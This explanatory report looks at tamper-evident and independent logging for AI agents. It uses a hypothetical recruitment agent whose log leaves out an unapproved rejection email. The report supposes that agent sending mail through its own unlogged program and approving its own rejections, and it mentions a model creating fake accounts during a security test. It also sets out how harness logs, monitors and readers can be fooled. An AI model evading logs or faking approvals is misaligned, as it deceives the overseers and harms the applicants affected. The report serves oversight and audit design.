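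A time stamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time, so, as Haber and Stornetta note, it is generally evidence only against back-dating. If the auditor receives one hash at 20:00, the harness could have fabricated all 59 entries at 19:59 and given them plausible times throughout the day. Checkpoints every ten minutes would make this harder, because an entry dated 14:02 that first appeared under the 17:50 checkpoint would need an explanation.

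Haber and Stornetta also describe a case in which a record can be neither backdated nor postdated. A telephone switch could process a call only if the call included linking information from the previous one. Making the call and time-stamping it would then be a single event. The recruitment log has no such connection to the mail service, so the service can send an email without a corresponding entry in the chain.

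### Proofs from a Merkle tree

To check entry 20 against the auditor's copy of h₅₉, an investigator needs h₁₉ and entries 20 to 59. This is quick for a log of 59 rejections, but it exposes 39 other people's data and becomes slow for a log of millions of entries. A Merkle tree allows a much shorter check.

The logger first hashes each entry separately. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root of the tree. The root depends on every entry, so an outsider can store it as a checkpoint, just as they could store h₅₉. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines how to handle totals that are not powers of two. The left side of the tree takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, so 59 entries divide into 32 and 27.

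An inclusion proof shows that a given entry belongs to the tree under a given root. For entry 20, the logger provides the entry and six hashes, which the investigator combines one at a time:

| Step | Hash provided covers | Combined result covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 19 | Entries 19–20 |
| 2 | Entries 17–18 | Entries 17–20 |
| 3 | Entries 21–24 | Entries 17–24 |
| 4 | Entries 25–32 | Entries 17–32 |
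| 5 | Entries 1–16 | Entries 1–32 |
| 6 | Entries 33–59 | Entries 1–59 |

If the final result equals the auditor's root, entry 20 was in the log, with exactly this content, when the auditor received that root. An edited entry would produce a different result, and nobody could find six hashes that would make the result match the root. The check gives the investigator no readable information about the other applicants.

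Six hashes are enough for any entry in this log because each step can double the number of entries covered, and six doublings reach 64. Entry 59 is on the smaller side of the tree and needs only four. Twenty doublings reach 1,048,576, so a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 paper *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* compared a hash chain with their tree for a log of 80 million events. The chain might need 800 MB to prove that the log contained a particular event, while the tree needed 3 KB.

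A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. Suppose the auditor stored a root in the afternoon, when the log had 40 entries, and another in the evening, when it had 59. The logger provides four hashes, covering entries 1–32, 33–40, 41–48 and 49–59. The auditor combines the first two to recompute the afternoon root and all four to recompute the evening root. If both results match the stored roots, nobody changed, removed or reordered the first 40 entries between the afternoon and the evening.

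These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger may be dishonest but that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They note that the logger can tamper undetected with any event it knows nobody will ever check. They also assume that programs follow the rules when they submit events. A malicious program could submit false or meaningless data, which the tree would preserve.

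A dishonest logger might also keep two logs, each of which would pass every check, and show one to the employer and the other to the authority. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot rule this out by itself, so users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. The employer and the authority could expose this by comparing roots. If the logger signs every root, it cannot later deny having issued both. The logging software Trillian does this, according to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*.

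Tamper evidence can conflict with data protection, since deleting an old application from a hash chain looks like tampering. Crosby and Wallach's design lets a log's operator delete old events under agreed rules and prove that no others were removed. Alternatively, the employer can chain only the hashes, store the personal data separately in encrypted form, and destroy the decryption key after the retention period. The chain will still verify, but it is less clear whether destroying the key counts as erasure under EU data protection law.

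### A valid chain with a missing email

Suppose the harness logs the 37th rejection, the agent then sends one email through a program of its own, and the harness logs the next rejection as entry 38. The harness calculates h₃₈ from h₃₇ and entry 38, as the formula requires. The unlogged email is not an input to any hash.

Every check now succeeds. The 59 hashes follow from one another, the sequence numbers run from 1 to 59 without a gap, and the signature is valid. The auditor's copy of h₅₉ matches, and the logger can produce an inclusion proof for every entry and a consistency proof for every pair of roots. The file could be byte-for-byte identical to one from a day on which the agent really sent 59 rejections, so no calculation on the file alone can distinguish the two days, however strong the cryptography.

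The chain protects false entries in the same way. It would protect a default entry of "reviewed by a person" from later editing, whether or not it was true. This protection may make the entry more persuasive than it should be, because a reader could take a successful check of the chain as confirmation that the entry is true.

The chain still helps explain the gap. If the log matches the checkpoint from 20:00, nobody has deleted the sixtieth entry since then. Either the harness never wrote it, or somebody removed it and rebuilt the chain before 20:00. With a checkpoint after every entry, an investigator could rule out later removal. The provider also can't fill the gap unnoticed, because any entry added now will appear after the checkpoint. When the rejected applicant produces the email, the provider won't be able to supply an inclusion proof for it.

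Certificate Transparency comes closer to a complete log by relying on a rule outside the log. It records the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers to eventually refuse certificates that are not in a log, which would make unlogged certificates nearly useless and give issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. Website owners can also search the logs for certificates they never requested. By contrast, a rejection email reaches the applicant even if the harness has not logged it.

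The constructions differ in whose changes they expose and from when:

| Construction | Whose changes it exposes | From what moment |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Anyone unable to rewrite all the later hashes | Once further entries follow |
| Signature on the latest hash | Anyone without the private key | When the logger signs |
| Keys replaced and erased | An intruder who takes over the logger | When the logger erases the key for that entry |
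| Outside checkpoint or time stamp | Anyone, including a log keeper with all the keys | When the outsider receives the hash |
| Merkle tree with an outside root | The same as a checkpoint, with much shorter proofs | When the outsider receives the root |

All five secure integrity in the narrow sense that entries have not changed since a certain moment, but they do not ensure that the entries are accurate or that the log is complete. A time stamp does, however, limit how far someone can back-date an entry.

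The draft European standard uses "integrity" to mean both accuracy and completeness. A provider could therefore say its hash-chained log has integrity and be right in the cryptographer's sense but wrong in the standard's. An assessor who tested only the hashes and signatures would pass the log with 59 valid entries.

### Designs for agent logs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes the most thoroughly measured design for agents, which combines nearly all of these methods. The recorder intercepts an agent's tool calls and writes a structured entry for each, with eight fields that include the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what ran and what changed as a result. The entry leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning text varies between models and may be confidential. For the recruitment agent, such an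 entry could link a rejection to its approval.

The recorder chains the entries and groups them into batches, each with a Merkle root. It combines each root with the one before and stores the 32-byte result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The blockchain serves as the outside checkpoint.

The full system adds only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which already takes 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The paper's summary gives the overhead as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but its detailed results show that these are totals that include plain logging. For the recruitment agent's 259 entries a day, the added time and storage come to some 7 milliseconds and 62 kilobytes. Closing a batch takes longer, around 30 milliseconds.

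Storing a checkpoint after every 100 events would cost $6,885 for 100,000 events on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and projected the prices. They assumed one event per second, which leaves at most 100 seconds of entries without a checkpoint. The recruitment agent is much slower, so it would take about three hours to fill a batch, and the last 59 entries of an eight-hour day would wait until the next day for a checkpoint. Smaller batches or checkpoints at fixed times would fix this delay at little cost.

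To test the system, the researchers edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and also created forked versions of the log:

- The chain alone caught every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed those at the last entry, which had no successor to expose them.
- Adding the Merkle trees closed that gap.
- Only the blockchain checkpoints exposed the forks.

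The full system caught every attack and raised no false alarms. With so few positions and artificial data, this result mainly confirms that the software implements the mathematics correctly. None of the attacks withheld an event from the recorder, which would leave no trace of the event there, and Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude completeness from their goals. They also accept that nobody can trust new entries once an attacker controls the machine, and that an operator could delay a checkpoint to gain time to make changes.

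Some of the benefit for investigators comes from the structured entries, not the cryptography. In a simulated attack, the researchers looked for the one policy check that mattered. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured field returned just the correct one. The plain log was very basic, so a well-designed ordinary log might do as well as the structured one.

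Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and where the parties have agreed on a time-stamping authority, using it may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They see the advantage of a blockchain in disputes between parties who never agreed on whom to trust. A rejected applicant and an employer are usually in that position. The applicant would still need the employer to disclose the log entry and its proof, because the blockchain holds only the hash.

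*Right to History* describes a Merkle log kept on the user's own computer. Only its software, PunkGo, can add entries, and an agent has to submit its actions to PunkGo. Recording an action takes about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the system handles around 400 actions per second. An inclusion proof took six hashes for a log of 50 entries and 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for one of 10,000. When the developer edited a stored entry without going through PunkGo, the proof for that entry failed.

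The paper lists completeness among the properties it establishes, but in a narrower sense than the one used here. PunkGo records every action an agent submits if the agent has permission and enough resource budget left. In one test, it recorded all 15 permitted actions and none of the five forbidden ones. An investigator would therefore find no sign that an agent had tried to exceed its permissions, although such attempts can be important evidence. The developer suggests logging them as an option.

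PunkGo also relies on the agent's account of what it did. For actions such as running a program, the agent itself performs the action and then reports hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that each hash has the right format, but not that it corresponds to any real data, so 64 invented characters would pass. The paper accepts this limit and presents the log as a lasting record of who claimed what, and when. In the terms used earlier, the log is a reliable trace of the agent's testimony. If the recruitment agent never reports the sixtieth email, PunkGo will not record it.

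K-Veritas, which Keita and Homan built for research experiments, also monitors the work as it runs. An outside service registers every run under observation, including failed and interrupted ones, and the final record shows how many runs took place and how many the researcher kept. This makes it harder to report only the best run. A similar count for the recruitment agent would expose a daily summary that left out failed attempts to send an email. Keita and Homan concede that the system does not cover runs made entirely outside the observer. The sixtieth email could have escaped the log in the same way.

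## Checking a log against a record the system did not write

To find out whether a log omits an email, an investigator needs a list of emails from another source. Financial auditors have long checked accounts against records from other sources. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, distinguishes occurrence, which means that the recorded transactions took place, from completeness, which means that the accounts include every transaction they should. The standard also treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone.

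An auditor can test both properties by reconciliation, which means checking each of two records against the other. An entry that appears only in an agent's log may describe something that did not happen, while an event that appears only in the other record is missing from the log.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested reconciliation on AI agents that repair software and compared it with two simpler safeguards, a hash chain and a careful reader. The title applies the courtroom term to a log backed only by its writer's word.

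### Logs that only the harness writes

The researchers first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, most of them harnesses for coding agents. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found none. Three frameworks kept a log that the software only adds entries to, and one of these logs had a checksum that the software itself calculates. The other 13 frameworks kept no such log.

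A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company reached the same verdict in 15 of the 16 cases and also found no framework that qualified. People reviewed the one disputed verdict and agreed with the first model, but they did not recheck the other 15. The audit left out products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code, so it does not show what commercial recruitment agents do.

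To test what a hash chain adds, the researchers gave one to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In 14 others, it added a statement the model had never produced, saying that every test had passed. As expected, the chain verified on all 28 logs.

Another harness, SWE-agent, lost information without any interference. It is widely used in research and accepts one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several calls in one reply, or a call with an argument that SWE-agent did not accept, the harness rejected the reply and requested a new one. It saved neither the rejected reply nor a record of the rejection. Across 28 runs, the logs lacked 37 of the 412 calls the model had made, and 19 runs were affected. Of the missing calls, 21 were lost because the model had sent several at once, 14 because of the argument, and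 two for unknown reasons.

SWE-agent does not carry out the calls it refuses, so these gaps mostly concern what the model tried to do. But if the recruitment agent's model asked to reject three applicants in one step and the harness refused, an employer monitoring the agent would probably want to know about the attempt. Of the study's 365 unaltered logs, only 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, but an investigator could not identify those 33 from the files alone.

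### How well readers notice a false log

A careful reader might notice inconsistencies in a log. To measure this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 software-repair tasks, limiting each run to seven minutes. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. They used Claude Sonnet 5 for 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro for another 140, and GPT-5.5 for 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

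Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read logs from these runs. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. The models had to determine what the agent had done, which fault it had worked on, and whether anybody had altered the log.

On the runs that Sonnet drove, Sonnet named the fault in 91% of cases, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, none of them exceeded 17%. Five people read one log per task, and their majority answer named the fault in 11 of 14. Sonnet named the fault in 64% of runs from the two outside items alone, so the log was not the only source of this success.

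The readers were much worse at judging what their answers rested on, and often mistook the agent's testimony for a trace. They quoted the passages they relied on and said whether each was corroborated, meaning it rested on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then identified who had written each passage. Sonnet called 87% of its quotations corroborated, but the rule confirmed only 69%. For DeepSeek the figures were 94% and 48%, and for Gemini 96% and 41%.

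The rule was also lenient, because it accepted tool output that the harness itself had saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from the two outside items. People who judged 100 of the quotations agreed with the rule on 82. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Sonnet would again overrate its evidence by at least 10 percentage points, and the gap was 30 points.

To study altered logs, the researchers copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy by removing, rewriting or inventing a piece of text. Each reader judged the original and the copy in separate sessions. Twenty people also did the task, with three people per log and no one seeing both versions.

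| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 of 115 | 6 of 115 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98 of 115 | 48 of 115 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 of 115 | 23 of 115 | 33 |
| People, by majority of three | 42 of 115 | 11 of 115 | 31 |

Gemini flagged 85% of the alterations but also 42% of the unaltered logs, while Sonnet flagged 49% and 5%. The gap between the two rates is almost the same for both models, which suggests that Gemini's higher detection rate came mainly from flagging logs more readily.

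Readers caught invented passages more often than omissions. Sonnet caught 66% of the invented passages and 39% of the omissions, DeepSeek caught 80% and 22%, and people caught 46% and 35%. If an employer's log lacks a rejection email, a reader may therefore not notice that it is missing.

These rates apply to careful changes, and cruder ones would be easier to catch. The researchers had repaired their alteration program until Sonnet, shown the two copies side by side, could no longer reliably pick the altered one. DeepSeek still picked it 61% of the time, slightly better than chance.

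Asking the models directly whether a log was honest did not help them detect omissions. The researchers showed Sonnet and DeepSeek the false aider logs, along with honest ones, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Sonnet labeled 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek labeled 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 honest ones as unfaithful. Both did better with the invented statement about passing tests, which Sonnet flagged in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11. When the researchers had asked Sonnet only what happened, it quoted that statement as the agent's report in all 14.

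Information can also be lost between the log and its reader. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) examines a program that converts agent logs into text for a model to judge. If the program copies only messages, it drops any action that appears only in a tool-call field. The text still matches its recorded hash, and the judges in the study did not identify the missing calls.

### What an outside ledger caught

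A harness has to exchange messages with the model and act on the computer, whatever it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues recorded both kinds of activity with programs outside the harness. One program copied every request to the model and every reply, and another recorded each process that started and each file that changed. The researchers combined these records into a ledger and protected it from later edits with a hash chain and outside time stamps.

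To reconcile the ledger with a log, software splits both into units, such as one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool's output. It then makes two comparisons:

- It looks in the log for each unit of model traffic in the ledger. If a unit is missing, the log has omitted it.
- It looks in the ledger for each unit in the log. If a unit has no counterpart, the harness has invented or rewritten it.

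A harness also legitimately adds some text itself, such as error messages, so the second comparison needs a list of exemptions. The researchers defined the exemptions by a unit's position in the log rather than its wording, which a forger could imitate.

The two comparisons exposed all 28 of the false aider logs. The researchers then tested them as an auditor would use them, on one unfamiliar log at a time:

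| Runs | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Inventions found | Total | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the DeepSeek runs makes the check look more accurate than it is, because the researchers added some exemptions after reading those logs. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the check would have flagged 37 of the 115. The GPT-5.5 results are better evidence because the researchers fixed every rule before the logs existed. However, they had to correct how they counted omissions for one of the two harnesses they added later, because their original script could not read that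 harness's database properly.

A check that is too lax to detect anything would also raise no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged every one. The search for omissions reported gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs from the first three harnesses, all of them SWE-agent logs that really lacked tool calls.

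Next, the researchers gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to slip one false passage into each of 100 logs. The check caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it tested only whether the ledger contained the text. A stricter version, in which each unit of the ledger can match only one unit of the log, caught all 50 attempts in the second of two rounds, after a small repair. It also raised two false alarms on 21 unaltered logs from one harness. Emails need the same one-to-one matching, because otherwise a copied confirmation could pass as proof of a second message.

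#### When the harness also misleads the model

A harness could give the model false information as well as write it in the log, and the ledger would then record the falsehood as genuine model traffic. Dai and colleagues created this case by adding software that changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. There was a failing result to change in 11 of 14 runs.

The ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the false pass in each of these runs. But the ledger also held the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system to signal success or failure. The exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary ones.

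In two of the runs, the fault in the code was not fixed. Sonnet correctly reported this from the log alone, but reported both faults as fixed when it also had the ledger. A second record can thus make a reader more confident in a false statement if the reader mistakes proof that somebody made the statement for proof that it is true.

The ledger holds only the exit code for a run's last tool output, because that output never goes back to the model. The one rewrite that the check missed in the first GPT-5.5 test changed an output of this kind. The ledger also offers no protection against an operator who rewrites it. To guard against this, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in that test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

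In the first GPT-5.5 test, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much storage as the logs checked against it. Copying the traffic delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The study shows that a simple comparison of two records can find far more false entries and gaps than people or current models find by reading one. However, all the tasks were short software repairs in an environment that one team controlled, so the results do not establish how often a recruitment agent's log is wrong.

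### What records can settle in principle

Zhao and colleagues use logic to ask which conclusions any set of records could justify. They argue that an auditor can check a claim about an agent only if four things are fixed in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

"A recruiter approves every rejection" does not meet this test. A checkable version would say that, under version 2 of the employer's hiring policy, a signed-in recruiter approved every rejection email the agent sent that day, for its specific recipient, before it went out. Suppose three records bear on this claim. The harness writes the agent's log. The employer's mail gateway, the server that passes its outgoing email to the internet, logs deliveries. A separate approval server, which recruiters sign in to, logs their decisions.

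The auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the records show that they cover every rejection the agent sent and that each had the required approval.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent sent at least one rejection without approval. Because this depends on something being absent, the approval log must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

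The model behind these verdicts assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its own log but never invents one. It also assumes that an independent writer, such as the gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it, that the audited party can neither alter nor forge that writer's records, and that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. A decision rule is "sound" if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

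#### Two worlds with the same log

The central lemma concerns two possible histories that leave the same records in the agent's log. In one, the agent sends 59 rejections, all with approval, and the harness logs them. In the other, the agent also sends a sixtieth without approval, which the harness does not log. The claim that every rejection had approval is true only in the first history.

A rule that uses only this log must give both histories the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for one and "contradicted" for the other, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

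*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports the same limit in a simulated customer-support desk. Four types of planted fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A language model that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the corresponding fault-free runs exactly as often, because their text was identical. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs. These were small models in an artificial setting, but the comparison shows that a better way of reading a record helps only if the record differs between faulty and fault-free runs.

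#### Coverage, authorization and completeness

Zhao and colleagues use the lemma to derive three conditions for supporting a claim. One of them, coverage, requires evidence that no violating action went unrecorded. The proof starts with a day on which the claim is true, then adds an unapproved email that the harness does not log. If the independent records would be the same on both days, the auditor cannot tell the days apart and cannot support the claim on either. A gateway log meets the condition only if the added email would have to appear in it.

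To confirm authorization, an auditor needs independent evidence that a person approved each action, including the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. If the gateway lists all 60 emails but the only sign of approval is the harness's entry "reviewed by a person", the auditor again cannot support the claim, because the harness could have written that entry whether or not anyone approved the emails. One approval may cover a batch of emails if it lists each one.

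The last condition is completeness, which is separate from integrity. A log that records 59 emails looks the same whether the system sent 59 or 60, so even a perfectly tamper-evident log cannot rule out a sixtieth email.

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it, which requires evidence about every email. One email is enough if the gateway's log shows that the agent sent a rejection and a complete approval log contains no approval for it. The claim is then false in every history that fits the records, even if most of the harness's log is lost.

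A court would not normally demand this much certainty. "Undecidable" means that the records are not enough to rule out one of the two histories, but one may still be far more likely. If the agent's log had matched the gateway's for the previous 300 days, a judge might reasonably accept the agent's log for a day on which the gateway's was lost. That inference would rest on the earlier comparisons, and it would be weaker if the harness tended to lose entries on unusual days.

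### How far the assumptions hold

The results about what records cannot prove still hold if the gateway makes mistakes, because more histories then fit the same records and certainty becomes harder to reach. The gateway's accuracy matters when an auditor wants to support or contradict a claim.

A mail gateway can record fairly accurately whether the applicant's mail server accepted an email. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Reliable Mail Receipt* reproduces the internet rule that a server replying "250 OK" to an email accepts responsibility for delivering it or passing it on. The gateway can log that reply, but its log would not show whether the email later landed in a spam folder. The gateway also passes on false statements unchanged, so if a rejection states that a recruiter has read the application, the gateway's copy proves only that the email contained that statement.

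The assumption that nothing bypasses the independent writer is more likely to fail. The gateway logs only the email that passes through it, and an agent with a web browser might contact an applicant through webmail or a job site's messaging function. The harness's log and the gateway's could then contain the same 59 emails, and reconciling them would reveal no discrepancy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that an auditor would also need something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

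Dai and colleagues enforced this condition in their first GPT-5.5 test by blocking every network connection except the one through their logging program. No other connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. An employer would find this harder, because a recruitment agent may need access to email, applicants' documents and several websites.

Whether a record is independent also depends on who is in dispute. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, the gateway and the approval server are independent because other teams run them. That may be enough when an employer investigates its own agent, but not when an applicant suspects the employer, since the employer controls all three records. Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company gives them electronic information from an outside source. The PCAOB requires them to find out how the company received and kept the information, and to test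 either whether the company changed it or whether its controls over the information work.

The employer does not control the applicant's own copy of the email or the records of the applicant's mail provider. *Notarized Agents* (2026) extends this idea by having each service that an agent contacts sign a receipt for what it received. The service must be independent, though, unlike the fake accounts that Claude Mythos 5 created during a security test.

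Two of the model's other assumptions can fail in ordinary use. The first is that the audited party never records an action that did not happen. A harness that writes "sent" too early can record an email that never goes out, and an auditor who trusts the log could then find an unapproved rejection that nobody received. It is safer to use the gateway's log to confirm that the email went out. The second assumption is that every approval comes from the account's holder. An agent that works in a recruiter's browser while the recruiter is signed in might be able to approve its own rejections.

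A missing approval proves a violation only if the approval log is complete, and completeness was also the doubt about the agent's log. The employer could avoid this problem by having the gateway block any rejection email that has no approval on file.

### Reconciling 59 entries with 60 deliveries

Suppose the investigator has the harness's log with 59 rejection emails and the gateway's log with 60 deliveries from the agent's account. The investigator matches individual messages by identifier, recipient and time, using each delivery only once, because comparing totals can miss errors. If the harness had also logged a rejection email that the mail service refused, both logs would show 60, and the false entry would hide the missing one.

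| Direction | Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| From the harness's log to the gateway's | All 59 entries match a delivery | The harness did not invent any of the logged rejections |
| From the gateway's log to the harness's | 59 deliveries match an entry and one does not | The harness's log lacks an email that left from the agent's account |

If the gateway's log is accurate and the unmatched message is a rejection sent to a different applicant, the harness's log does not list every rejection sent from that account, whatever caused the gap.

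The mismatch does not show who sent the email or why the entry is missing. For conflicting evidence, PCAOB tells auditors to carry out whatever further procedures are needed to resolve the conflict. It does not tell them simply to believe the outside source. Here, several explanations remain, and each calls for a different record:

| Possible explanation | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|
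| The mail system sent one of the 59 messages twice | Two deliveries with the same identifier and recipient |
| A recruiter or another program used the agent's account | The gateway's record of which program connected to it |
| The agent sent the email with a program of its own | A log entry for running a program at about that time |
| The harness carried out the request but failed to log it | An outside copy of the model's request to send the email |
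| Somebody deleted the entry | An outside checkpoint from before the deletion |

Duplicate delivery is a well-known email fault unrelated to AI. According to a memo in The RFC Archive, many duplicates occur when the receiving server has accepted a message but the sending server is not yet sure of this and sends it again. In the recruitment case, the investigator can rule out duplicate delivery because the sixtieth email went to an applicant who is not among the other 59 recipients.

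It is harder to rule out that another person or program sent the email from a shared account. Zhao and colleagues treat the verdict on a comparable email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it. Suppose the gateway also logged which program connected, and that entry identifies the agent's machine and a program that only the agent had started. This would contradict the claim that the harness logged every rejection the agent sent.

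The separate claim about approvals now depends on the approval server's log. If the log is complete and contains no approval for that applicant, it contradicts the claim, even if recruiters approved the other 59 rejections. If it contains an approval from before the email was sent, the employer's only proven failure is in its logging. If the log for that hour is lost, it remains impossible to tell whether a recruiter approved this rejection, and the loss is itself a record-keeping failure.

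Even a perfect match would have left most of the agent's log unchecked, because 200 of the day's 259 entries concern scores, and a score produces no email for the gateway to record. If the agent lowered an application from 71 points to 41 and the harness logged only the 41, both logs would look normal. An outside copy of the model's traffic might reveal the earlier score. The gateway also has no record of a rejection that the agent decided on but never sent, so an applicant still waiting for an answer may be missing from both logs.

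The two logs also would not show whether the sixtieth rejection was justified. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a tool history can show that a message was sent without showing which request authorised its recipient, which policy permitted it, whether it contained private data or who can retract it. The approval server could supply some of this information, but it could not show whether the recruiter who clicked "approve" had read the application.

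## What an independent logger needs

The employer's mail gateway exposed the sixtieth rejection because it kept its own list of deliveries. But the gateway belongs to the employer, covers only email and has no record of the agent's 200 scores. Whether a logger is independent depends on at least six questions, and each can have a different answer:

| Question | The harness's log | The mail gateway's log |
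|---|---|---|
| Who observes the event? | The harness, from the requests and replies it handles | The gateway, from the email itself |
| Where does the logger run? | In the same software as the agent | On a server that the IT department runs |
| Who chooses what to log? | The provider | The IT department |
| Who holds the storage and the keys? | Whoever runs the agent, and the agent may have access too | The IT department |
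| Can an action take place without reaching the logger? | Yes | Yes, unless it is an email sent through the gateway |
| Who reads the result? | Recruiters, if anyone | Usually nobody until there is a dispute |

A provider can improve one of these answers without changing the others. For example, if it moves the harness's log to a separate server, the agent can no longer edit stored entries, but the harness still observes the events. If the harness fails to report an email, the entry will be missing from the new server, as it would have been from the old file.

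*Agentic process evidence*, a design from the software company JFrog, relies on a trusted collector, the component that captures the agent's calls. The agent's tools must not be able to reach the log store or the signing key. If a session never reached the collector, the design treats the missing record as a failed check.

A separate team can still weaken a log by recording the wrong events. If the IT department kept only records of failed deliveries to save space, the gateway's log would not show the sixtieth email, because it arrived. Even with a complete second log, somebody has to compare it with the first to find an omission.

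### Independent of the system, the provider or the deployer

The argument about Article 12 concerns independence from the AI system. In a dispute that may not be enough, because the provider and the deployer may also prefer a particular version of events. The same record can be independent of one and controlled by another:

| Record | Independent of the agent? | Of its provider? | Of the employer? |
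|---|---|---|---|
| The harness's log, in a file on the employer's machine that the agent can edit | No | No | No |
| A sealed logging program that the provider runs on its own servers | Yes | No | Yes |
| The employer's mail gateway | Yes | Yes | No |
| The records of the applicant's mail company | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The provider's sealed logger would help an applicant who suspects the employer of deleting entries. It would be much less useful to an authority that suspects the provider of selling a defective logger. The applicant's mail company is usually independent of the provider, but not always, because a company such as Google both develops AI models and runs a large mail service.

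Different parties can also be the right source for different facts within one entry. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, describes a commercial system, running in a few private pilots, that approves agents' actions and logs the decisions. Its rule is that a fact should come from the party that could not lie about it undetectably. This gives three answers for a single request:

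- The customer's software calculates a hash of the action's full details, because no other party has them. The customer can check the hash against its own copy.
- Only the server may state which definition of the action applied. A false statement from the customer's software would be impossible to detect later.
- Both sides calculate a hash of the privacy rules they used. If the two differ, the log records the mismatch.

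Under the same rule, a logger recording a rejection email would take the recipient from the gateway, the pass mark from the employer's settings and the reviewer's identity from the server where recruiters sign in. The sign-in server matters because an agent can also ask a person to confirm an action in its own chat window. Zhao and colleagues report that, under a draft internet standard for agent identity, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft requires a link to a permission issued by a separate authorization server.

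### Five ways to record an agent's actions

Designers have proposed five main sources for a second record. Each would add something different to the case of the sixtieth rejection, and each requires trust in somebody:

| Source | What it could record about the sixtieth rejection | What an investigator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy on model and tool calls | The model's request to send the email and the mail tool's reply | The proxy's operator, and that the calls pass through the proxy |
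| Operating-system log | Which program connected to the mail server, and when | The operating system and the machine's administrator |
| Counterpart record | That a mail service accepted the message, and for whom | The service and its identification of the sender |
| Hardware-protected logger | The entries that reach it, with proof of which program stored them | The chip maker, the logging program and the source of the entries |
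| Outside custodian | The entries as they were on arrival | The custodian and whoever sends the entries |

#### Proxies

A proxy sits between the harness and the model, or between the harness and its tools, and copies the traffic. *Agentic process evidence* compares this with two methods that work from inside the harness. One uses hooks, which are signals the harness sends before and after a step such as a tool call. The other reads the transcript the harness keeps. Both can capture context that never crosses the network, but unlike a proxy, they depend on what the harness reports.

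A component on this path can also block a call. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the infrastructure around the agent writes an evidence package to append-only storage before it lets an action run. The package includes the action, the person or system behind it, the permission, the policy version and the decision. If the infrastructure cannot write the entry, it stops the action, so a logging failure does not leave a gap in the record. *Bounded Agents* concludes that every executed action has evidence, which holds for actions that must pass through this infrastructure.

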